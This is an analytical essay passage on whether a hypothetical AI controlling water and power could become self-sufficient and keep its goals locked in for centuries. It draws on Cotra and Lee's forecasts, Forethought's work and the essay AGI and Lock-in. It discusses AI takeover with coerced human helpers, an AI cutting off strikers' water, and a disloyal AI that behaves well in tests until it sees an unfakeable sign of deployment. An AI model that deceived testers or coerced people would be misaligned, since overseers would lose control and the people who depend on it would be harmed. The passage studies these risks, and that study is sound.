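Local archives on independent machines and regular practice would prevent much of this loss, but people would have to start both early. While experienced engineers still work at a plant, an AI can record them and help train apprentices, and the engineers can correct its mistakes. Sixty years later, it can teach only from what somebody thought to record, and its pupils can't tell that a lesson is wrong until they try to start the pumps.

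## Whether the system could keep running without people

Once a city's last engineers have died, its pumps will keep running only if the system that controls them can also repair them. No AI system could do that today. AI systems depend on people to replace failed parts in their data centres, maintain their overhead cables and mine the minerals for their chips.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, suggested in January 2026 that forecasters ask when AI will stop needing this labour. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with all the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every person died at once. An AI able to run a power station through robots is not self-sufficient if people still run the power stations and nobody has built the robots.

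A controlling system could manage with less than this, because it could last for centuries without growing as long as it replaced whatever wore out. But it would also have to maintain things that an AI population alone in the world could neglect, such as the water mains that people in the scenario still drink from.

### The chain from software to mines

Software upkeep is the part that AI has come closest to handling alone. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in a sector without human help. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to this point and may have passed it. Farming is nowhere near it, because if nobody could work on farms, the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero.

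The software needs working chips, and the chips need buildings, cooling and constant power. All of these wear out. Robots would have to do the repairs, so the system would have to make spare parts for the robots as well as for the power stations. In Cotra's account, to replace the chips, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. If a mine ran out, the system would have to find another source or redesign the product. It might also have to cope with pollution from its own factories and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

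A single gap in the system's production chain can limit everything else. Suppose, as an illustration, that the system can make every part of its machines except one small gear, and that it loses 5% of the machines each year. Without replacements, the share left after t years is 0.95^t, which is half after about 13.5 years (ln 2 divided by −ln 0.95) and about 8% after 50. If the system can build new machines equal to 2% of the original stock each year, the stock levels off at 40% of its original size, where yearly losses equal the number of new machines.

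Robot makers already have a bottleneck of this kind in planetary reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's output of each robot part with the number that a robot needs. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, but only about 3 million planetary reducers. A typical humanoid robot needs six reducers, so the world could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer went into one. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand once demand rises, since the gears are much easier to make than chips. But those suppliers employ people, and a system without people would have to expand the gear factories itself.

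The only attempt to rate the whole chain is *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024). Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, including self-diagnosis, spare parts and energy supply, and concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century with current technology. The difficulty ratings are weak evidence about dates because they came from language models answering from general knowledge.

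### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she has written that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

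Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones, and he doesn't think anyone has that prototype yet. He reasons from physical products he has reported on, such as Starship's small wheeled delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he watched them deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

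Cotra expects AI to surpass people at AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, self-sufficiency would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, because its companies already automate whatever they can.

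Neither forecast comes from a model that anyone could check. Much of the difference between them depends on whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware, since better software can be installed on every robot in a day but upgrading their hardware takes longer.

### Hands and touch

Lee thinks robot bodies are still far behind, especially the hands. A person can pick up an egg without crushing it because sensors in the skin detect how hard the fingers are pressing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). Some robot hands can move in more ways than a human hand, but Newman finds none that comes close to its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a single fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use.

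Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* gives her some support. The best robot hands now match or exceed human dexterity, though not sensitivity, and OpenAI's language model Astra taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm, although nobody had designed it to work in the physical world. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) cites one measure on which language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. But painting needs little force or delicate touch, so Astra's painting is better evidence about planning than about hands.

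The system might also manage with clumsy robots. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A controlling system could make this change gradually as it replaced old equipment, though its first robots would have to work with the existing small knobs.

### Repairs and reliability

Lee's other worry is durability. A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Frequent breakdowns need not stop the system if robots can repair each other. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the parts. The fleet then spends a fifth of its labour on repairs and has the rest for other work. If each repair took 120 hours, the robots could not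 keep themselves going, and a larger fleet would have the same problem.

Even the sturdier designs are modest by this standard. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. A joint that bent every two seconds, day and night, would reach that number in about 15 months.

Some evidence comes from humanoid robots already working in factories. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes one that worked for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, about a sixth of the time available. It loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in an area prepared for that one task, while people nearby dealt with anything unusual. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids in a Chinese bearing workshop handled over 60,000 parts in a year,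 with a success rate above 98%. They took 35 to 40 seconds to do a job that takes a skilled worker 15. At that pace, one robot could have handled all the parts in under 700 hours, so the dozen must have been idle for most of the year. City News Service estimates that humanoids are at least eight years away from doing harder car-making jobs, such as installing wiring.

Robots are improving quickly at easy jobs. Xiaomi says that its humanoid's success rate at supplying nuts to a car assembly line rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, against about 99% for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that the robot could still fail almost eight times in an eight-hour shift, twice as often as a person. It also notes that nobody outside the company knows how often staff stepped in or how much servicing the robot needed.

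Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a repair has 50 steps and each goes right 98% of the time, a robot gets through all 50 without a mistake in only about 36% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in about 95%. A robot can correct a mistake by trying again, but only if it detects the mistake. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* describes a test at a Shanghai shop in which six robots completed 1,730 tasks. During the test, one cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route, wandered out of the shop and failed to return to its place. In a power station without staff, another robot would have had to fetch it.

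### How many robots, and how long they last

Cotra and Lee say they would watch how fast factories produce humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* puts the 2025 figure higher, at over 20,000, but reports that only about 10% went into real-world use. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two estimates of world shipments, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 ordinary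 industrial robots installed in 2024.

Production of humanoid robots could rise much faster if they became useful. Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Their estimate assumes that people run the expansion. At 10 million a year, the robot factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, not counting the people who make the parts.

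The size of the fleet also depends on how long each robot lasts. Factories that make 3 million robots a year can sustain a fleet of at most 3 million if each robot lasts one year, or 30 million if each lasts ten. Lee's doubts about durability therefore apply to Cotra's production trend as well, because the faster robots wear out, the more of each year's output goes to replacing them.

### What chip-makers know

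Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI with only the textbooks would have the same difficulty.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions how profitable automation would be, since the owner of a factory without people would gain rather little if it saved only their wages and made chips no faster. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips already strains TSMC,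 the Taiwanese company that makes them, so anything that helped to build more factories would be valuable.

This seems right for chip factories but less convincing for the thousands of suppliers they depend on. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there may be little incentive to train an AI on each obscure component. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, much as language models learned both coding and essay-writing from broad training.

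Once the experienced staff are gone, the AI has to rediscover by experiment whatever they knew that it never recorded. Each failed experiment uses time and materials that it may need for repairs.

### How many people the system would still need

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far the number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could work with only thousands of people. Lee expects the system to need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do all but 1% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

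Suppose the AI supply chain takes the work of 50 million people. If machines do 99% of that work, the rest still takes half a million people. Machines would have to do 99.99% of it to bring the number down to 5,000. Lee recalls that the self-driving car company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard. Nobody has yet counted which jobs in the supply chain need a person. Cotra would like someone to do this and track the number over time.

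### Working under the system's direction

An AI might direct people to do physical work long before robots can do all of it. Cotra describes labourers who wear head-mounted cameras and get instructions through earpieces. Such a worker could fit a valve correctly without knowing what flows through it. Lee thinks this arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the labourers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

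Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that having AI direct workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing average workers closer to the best would roughly double output, running all organisations as well as the top firms are run would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. These gains multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The tripling is the least certain, since a top firm may owe its success to a good location or product that better management can't copy.

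People whose labour the system needs might be able to bargain with it. Yamakawa suggests that humanity could deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this leverage, but warns that an AI meant to preserve itself could then come into conflict with people.

The workers' leverage depends partly on who can hold out longer. If machines wear out at 5% a year and every maintenance worker went on strike for a month, the system would lose less than half of 1% of its machines. If it responded by cutting off the strikers' water, and their city had three days' supply, they would have to give in within days. Crews who deal with urgent faults are in a stronger position, because a storm can bring down a power line that a data centre needs the same night.

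Earpieces also make workers easier to replace. Power engineers can win a strike today because few other people can do their jobs, but an AI that can talk any healthy adult through a repair can replace them. A strike would then succeed only if nearly everyone joined, and the strikers would have to organise it over telephones that the system runs. A system that needed tens of millions of workers would still struggle to replace them all. If it needed only a few thousand, it could pay them very well or threaten them, and nobody else could put pressure on it by refusing to work. Cotra considers this the dangerous range because a small number of coerced or willing helpers might then be enough for an AI takeover.

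Workers have physical access to the machines, so they could break the pumps they repair. Threatening to do so might win them better food or shorter hours. But to change how the system runs the water supply, they would need to know what to ask for, and people who have only ever followed instructions from an earpiece may not.

### How fast an automated industry could grow

If robots could do all physical work, they could also build more robots and robot factories. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. It would begin with AI-directed human labour, continue with fully autonomous factories and perhaps end with machines that build things on an atomic scale, known as nanotechnology.

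Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies. The first is based on American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate the capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers on $40,000 a year would do so in about five months. Building new factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, and free AI management would shorten it to about one. Forethought's estimate for the real world is something like a few years.

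Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings and the first takes a year, the robots double three times at one year each, then three times at six months each, and so on. The total time is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) years, which never exceeds six years, so growth would run into physical limits before then. Forethought suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days, based on a comparison with rats and fruit flies.

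Forethought describes this as a rough research note, and a single bottleneck could change its result. If some kind of machine gets cheaper much more slowly than robots do, it limits how fast production of everything that needs it can grow. The calculation also assumes the level of robot skill that Cotra and Lee disagree about. If people still had to do 1% of the work in every product, a fixed workforce could produce at most 100 times as much as it could without machines. Growth would stop there, leaving an enormous industrial base that still needed people.

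Cotra sees another way for AI to become self-sufficient, which might not require humanoid robots. Very capable AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks AI might eventually manage this, but that it could take decades. People couldn't predict this from production trends, so slow progress in robotics is only limited reassurance.

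### If self-sufficiency comes late

If Lee's median is right, AI can't do without people until about 2076. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also cause its own collapse. Nor could a system that wasn't yet self-sufficient run for centuries after people had abandoned it, or keep everyone from its controls indefinitely without employing anyone.

Needing human workers doesn't rule out a takeover, since Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world securely while still relying on people for essential physical work. A system could also keep people from its controls for a long time without any workers. In the earlier illustration, a system that began with one spare for every machine could replace its 5% annual losses for 20 years, and would not fall to half its working machines until more than 33 years after the last worker left. Design faults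 or shocks could bring it down sooner.

Such a system could outlast its spare parts only if people kept working for it without gaining any say over what it does. They might work for wages, out of belief or from fear, and over 50 years it would need to recruit their children too. If Cotra is right, it might need human workers only until about 2036.

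## How the system's goals could stay the same for centuries

A system that kept its pumps and power stations working for 300 years might still end up with different goals from the ones it started with, as most human institutions do over that time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI's goals could be far more stable. They assume that people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think people could then build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They focus on whether this is technically feasible and say much less about whether anyone would do it.

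### From stored goals to suppressed rivals

The founders of such an institution would store its goals digitally, correct errors in the stored data before they built up, and keep copies around the world. AI systems that shared the goals would pursue them and suppress any rival strong enough to overthrow the institution.

Written rules are a poor way to store goals, because the people who write them can't foresee every case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of modern medicine. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing goals in a mind. An AI could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and the institution could start up a copy of it whenever a new case arose. For example, a rule that hospitals get water first in a drought doesn't settle whether a dialysis clinic counts as a hospital. An AI that had talked the rule over with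 the founders could probably give the answer they would have given.

The institution also needs AI that is aligned with its goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so its AI wouldn't have to outperform unaligned AI, and the founders could use slow and expensive methods to check it. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' own, since they might accept a small mismatch if the alternative was to hand power to many future generations, each with somewhat different values from the last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could solve this version with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that people will do so before deploying AGI widely.

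### Correcting errors with copies

Suppose the system keeps several copies of its goals, compares them every month, and overwrites any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming corrupt between checks, a single copy would last about 830 years on average.

With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two go bad in the same month. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance, p, of going bad in a given month, the three possible pairs give a chance of about 3p², or 3 in 100 million. With five copies, at least three must go bad in the same month. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10p³, or 1 in 100 billion. A million years contains 12 million monthly checks.

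| Copies | Chance of failure at each check | Expected failures in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 3 in 100 million | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00012 |

Going from three copies to five makes failure 3,000 times less likely.

Finnveden estimated how many copies it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) unchanged for a billion years. He used a published error rate for computer memory and assumed that the system would compare the copies of each bit once a day and reset them all to the majority value. Without copies, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors, but with five it has a 99.99% chance of picking up none. Finnveden would also keep five copies at each of five sites, in case an earthquake destroyed one site, for a total of 25 petabytes.

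*AGI and Lock-in* also considers whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful competitors. Backing up everything this way would be a serious handicap, but protecting only the most important files, such as the minds that make the final decisions, would take few resources. The same method can protect calculations if several computers carry out each step and pass on the most common result.

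All these figures depend on the copies going wrong independently, which they would not do if the software that compares them had a defect. Finnveden's scheme also requires electricity and replacement hardware for the whole billion years, so the goals can last only as long as the system can maintain itself.

### Why governments have changed until now

No government has been nearly this permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four causes of past political change and argues that each could disappear.

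Foreign intervention is the most obvious way that an institution's goals get changed or cut short. Hitler's government called itself a thousand-year empire but lasted 12 years, because Germany lost a war. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan's government had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If one institution ran the whole world, as in Bostrom's singleton, there would be no outsiders to defeat or influence it.

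Leaders also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Formation Research gives the example of North Korea, where each new leader brought some variation despite the regime's efforts to preserve itself. An AI needn't age, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If he is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and ending ageing would add little stability by itself.

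New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if people or machines had invented everything important. It could end much sooner if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, but aligned AI would do neither. Rebels would have to defeat a loyal army, and they would have little chance if the institution were much stronger than its population.

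Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), makes a similar list but thinks technology is much less likely to remove competition between societies. Two governments could each have complete control at home and still attack each other. He suggests this competition might end if one of them got far ahead, if they agreed to divide up territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. He is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in and calls it one of the less developed parts of his work.

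### The assumption of dominance

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes there is little competition to begin with. Its claim about rivals applies to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI systems, and tries to keep its power. Such an institution could assign each person a loyal AI that watches them all the time.

By the essay's figures, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people round the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. They also think an institution could manage with less surveillance, since it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming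 a rival power or settling in space beyond its reach.

A system might run all the infrastructure without this kind of dominance, and in that case an army could destroy every stored copy of its goals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that error correction and copies stored in different places could preserve the system's goals, and that a dominant institution could resist disruption. They are less certain that people could align the AI and keep it aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of change. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

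"AGI and Lock-in" expresses particular confidence that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because a civilisation could last that long without any progress. It also says that a society could probably remain stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens, but its firmer claim is that this has at least a 20% chance of being feasible. A system that only had to last for centuries would need to stay stable for much less time, though its AI would still need to stay aligned.

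### Why a system that learns can drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs its program correctly. But if the program is meant to learn, running it correctly changes the system. Suppose an AI starts with the goal of giving every household enough water. Over 200 years it learns that complaints usually stop after a week, and it gradually comes to treat silence as a sign that people have enough. This gradual, unintended change in the goals a system pursues is called value drift, and here it happened without any corrupted data or computing errors.

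Training a present-day AI model adjusts one large set of numbers, which determines both what the model can do and what it tends to do. If its goals were instead in a separate file that learning never changed, the institution could easily prevent drift by keeping enough copies of that file, and could let the rest of the AI change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that humans, the only general intelligence anyone has observed, also seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AGI is similar, new experience might occasionally shift its values.

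Human values change with learning, hunger, age and social pressure. An AI's developers could leave out some of these causes, but the system would still have to learn, because otherwise it would soon make bad decisions in a changing world.

Even a goal in a separate file has to refer to things in the world, and the system's concepts of those things may change. Suppose the goal sets the water supply by household, and people move from private homes into large shared halls. The system would have to decide what "household" meant. It might count each hall as one household and cut the water supply drastically, even though the wording of the goal had not changed.

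### Remedies for drift and their costs

The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested. This is easy with software, but each reset also erases what the AI has learned. A controller reset every month would repeatedly lose information such as which dam leaks. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore recommends frequent resets for tasks that need little experience. For longer tasks, less experienced copies would supervise the AI and block any catastrophic action. These supervisors might not understand everything the AI did, so they could miss smaller mistakes.

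For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it to judge. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But someone would first have to brief the copy on what had changed since the original was saved, and the briefing might determine its verdict. To check for this, the institution could give several copies the evidence in different orders and let them criticise each other's briefings. If the verdicts depended on the order, that would suggest something was wrong, but the institution still might not know which verdict its founders would have wanted.

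Voting among copies of the AI can remove random drift. If five copies act as judges and each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is less than 1%. The extra judges require only more computing power. But because they are copies of the same AI, an argument that misleads one may mislead them all, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

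The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies. A disloyal AI might recognise a test and behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. To catch it, the testers would have to read its internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could develop AI transparent enough for this, if it was willing to make large sacrifices. The institution might also have to stop improving its AI, so that no system became cleverer than its testers.

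Some of these methods would be seriously unethical to use on human minds, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that the same methods might harm AI systems that can suffer.

The most drastic remedy is to avoid new ideas. If an argument led judges to disagree or to doubt the founding principles, the institution could use simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it from all the other judges. When it had to make a decision, it could choose a mediocre but safe option. It could go further and halt progress in philosophy, and then in technology, so that its systems never encountered a case the founders hadn't considered.

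Stopping all research to prevent goal drift would lead to stagnation. The controlling system might have no answer to a new crop disease, and millions of people could starve while its goals stayed the same. A system whose goals included growth would have a reason to continue research and accept some risk of drift.

Avoiding new ideas might not work. One commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI finds a convincing argument that a new design would do this twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but it convinces all the civilisation's AI systems because they share the same flaw in reasoning, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Every stored copy of the goal is intact, and every AI believes it is serving that goal. The commenter doubts that anyone could build a filter to catch all such arguments,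 especially since new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely.

A commenter replying in the same discussion suggests being "unreasonably conservative" by confining most AI systems to narrow jobs, with a few working on engineering and none on anything that looks like ethics, but adds that this seems like a bad idea. The commenter also objects that calling lock-in feasible means little without saying what it would sacrifice. If the only reliable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value, knowing that would matter more than knowing the method existed. This criticism seems fair. It does not refute the claim that lock-in is technically feasible, but it makes it less likely that a capable system would choose to remain stable regardless of the sacrifice.

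### Lock-in by stages

The institution would not need all these safeguards on its first day. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

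Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, however long it lasts. They then have a 59% chance of lasting five periods, or 310 years, and are almost certain to fall in the long run. If the risk instead halves with each new period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of staying in power never drops below about 81%. Making each period longer is therefore not enough unless the risk per period also falls fast enough.

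A controlling system could go through the same stages without any leaders. In its first decade, it might only reject commands without a valid signature. By its third decade, it might make its own spare parts, and by its sixth, nobody alive would know how to replace it.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a single world power. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's systems would do. If defence became permanently easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely, so the initial division of territory would matter a great deal. Rulers could also prevent rebellion by designing the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of children, to approve of the regime.

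He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value (how much possible futures differ in how good they are) by about a third. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is a personal judgement, and he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

One of his more hopeful examples is the American constitution, which has preserved some of its founders' liberal values for more than two centuries. He imagines AI enforcing institutions based on those values far into the future. But Americans have amended the constitution 27 times, including to abolish slavery, so its history is evidence that values can survive in a document people can change. It is much weaker evidence that they would survive in a document nobody could change.

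### Doubts about lasting stability

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by MacAskill, objects that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Companies, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it also changes and degrades. Hanson also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module. For values to be locked in, he argues, a power would have to keep its own values stable and also take over the world. The only route to this he sees in the book is a single AI that suddenly pulls far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

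The comparison with companies weakens the claim that immortality alone keeps goals stable more than it weakens the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. Companies change partly because new people with their own interests join them, whereas an institution run by copies of one tested AI would have no such newcomers. The example of software is harder to answer, because people keep rewriting programs as the world changes, and a controlling system would have to rewrite its own programs for the same reason.

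*Until the stars burn out* argues that even a tiny yearly chance of a locked-in state ending adds up over time. If the chance is k each year, the state lasts about 1/k years on average, so a chance of one in a million gives an average of about a million years. The essay's guess, made with only about 50% confidence, is that k lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion.

For a system that only has to last for centuries, k can be much higher. If k is 1 in 1,000, the state has a 74% chance of lasting 300 years. If k is 1 in 100, the chance is only 5%. The doubt therefore applies much more strongly to claims about billions of years than to the claim that a system could outlast everyone now alive and their grandchildren.

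*Until the stars burn out* also points out that an AI may deliberately end a locked-in arrangement without any change in its goals. If the arrangement was only a means to something else, a more capable AI might find a better means. Suppose a controlling system supplies a city because it needs the residents to repair its machines. Once robots can do the repairs, it might stop supplying the city even though its goal has not changed.

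In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik writes that an advanced civilisation would have a strong incentive to preserve its goals, but he thinks this would be very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones. He is unsure whether it would succeed. Even if it did, its values might by then have drifted far from those of present-day humans.

### When the original goals were wrong

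The argument for stability mostly concerns founders who choose a goal and build AI that shares it. *AGI and Lock-in* excludes the question of whether institutions could be stable after a takeover by misaligned AI, but most of the methods it describes would work just as well for a bad goal as for a good one. If the goal contains a mistake, keeping five copies preserves the mistake, and resetting the system restores it.

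Suppose a ministry tells the controlling system to supply water to everyone on the official register of residents. The ministry later closes, and nobody adds new names. As registered residents die, the system shuts off their taps, which leaves the unregistered young people who shared them without water. A fresh copy of the original AI would confirm that the instruction hasn't changed, and five judges might all agree. Because these safeguards check for departures from the original goal, they wouldn't detect the problem.

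An AI that understood why the ministry wrote the rule might supply the children anyway, but only if it cared about the rule's purpose as well as its wording. Its makers would have had to make it care about the purpose from the start.

In an ordinary city, a parent would complain about an error in the register and an official would correct it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. People who have lost access to the controls have lost those sources too, so a small error in the founding instructions could last as long as the system does.

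Drift in the system's goals would be dangerous for people to rely on, even if it seemed like their best hope. If the goals keep most people fed and supplied with water, a random change is more likely to harm them than to help. People have less to lose from drift if the goals are already terrible, but nothing steers it towards what they need.

Keeping goals stable might also be harder for a misaligned system. To replace itself with a more capable AI, it would have to make sure that the new one shared its goals, which is the problem its own makers failed to solve. It could solve the problem, stop upgrading, or accept that its goals might change with each new version. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for the second option, since an institution could stop improving its AI. A misaligned system might therefore stagnate to protect its goals.

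Formation Research accepts that digital error correction could make lock-in extremely stable, and proposes weakening that error correction. Developers could add random errors to an AI's settings while it runs, make it restart regularly, or give it a limited lifespan. The errors would probably make the AI worse at everything, including the jobs people want it to do. Restarts could backfire, because an institution would also reset an AI to an earlier state to protect the institution's goals from drift. Restarts would help only if someone else could take control during the interruption, or if the world had changed so much that the restarted AI could not regain control.

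A limited lifespan avoids that problem, but a city that still depended on the system at the shutdown date, set decades earlier, would lose its water. Formation Research concedes that a built-in restart would also fail if the AI could change its own design. Developers would have to install any of these measures while people still had access to the system, when they could also correct its goals directly.

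## How a system that nobody can repair could break down

A controlling system could keep its goals intact for centuries and still break down. When ordinary infrastructure develops a serious fault, somebody outside it usually intervenes. The manufacturer recalls a bad part, or the owner replaces the software. Nobody could do this for the controlling system. It would have to detect every fault itself and repair it with its own robots and spare parts, or with whatever human workers it still had.

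### Defects that every copy shares

Suppose a city has three backup controllers, any of which can run the water supply, and each has a chance p of failing in a given year. Reliability engineers separate failures that strike one unit alone from common-cause failures, which disable all the backups at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of each unit's failures that have a common cause. The chance that all n backups fail in the same year is then roughly

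((1 − β)p)^n + βp.

If p is 1% and β is 5%, the probability that all three backups fail independently is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The probability that a common cause disables all three is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, which is nearly 600 times as high. A fourth backup would make the first probability about a hundred times smaller but would not change the second.

Similar units tend to share failures. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Copies of one AI system have the same maker and training, and probably get the same updates, so a single controller tends to raise β. If infrastructure has separate owners, a bad update to one company's software leaves the others running, unless they all use the same product, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

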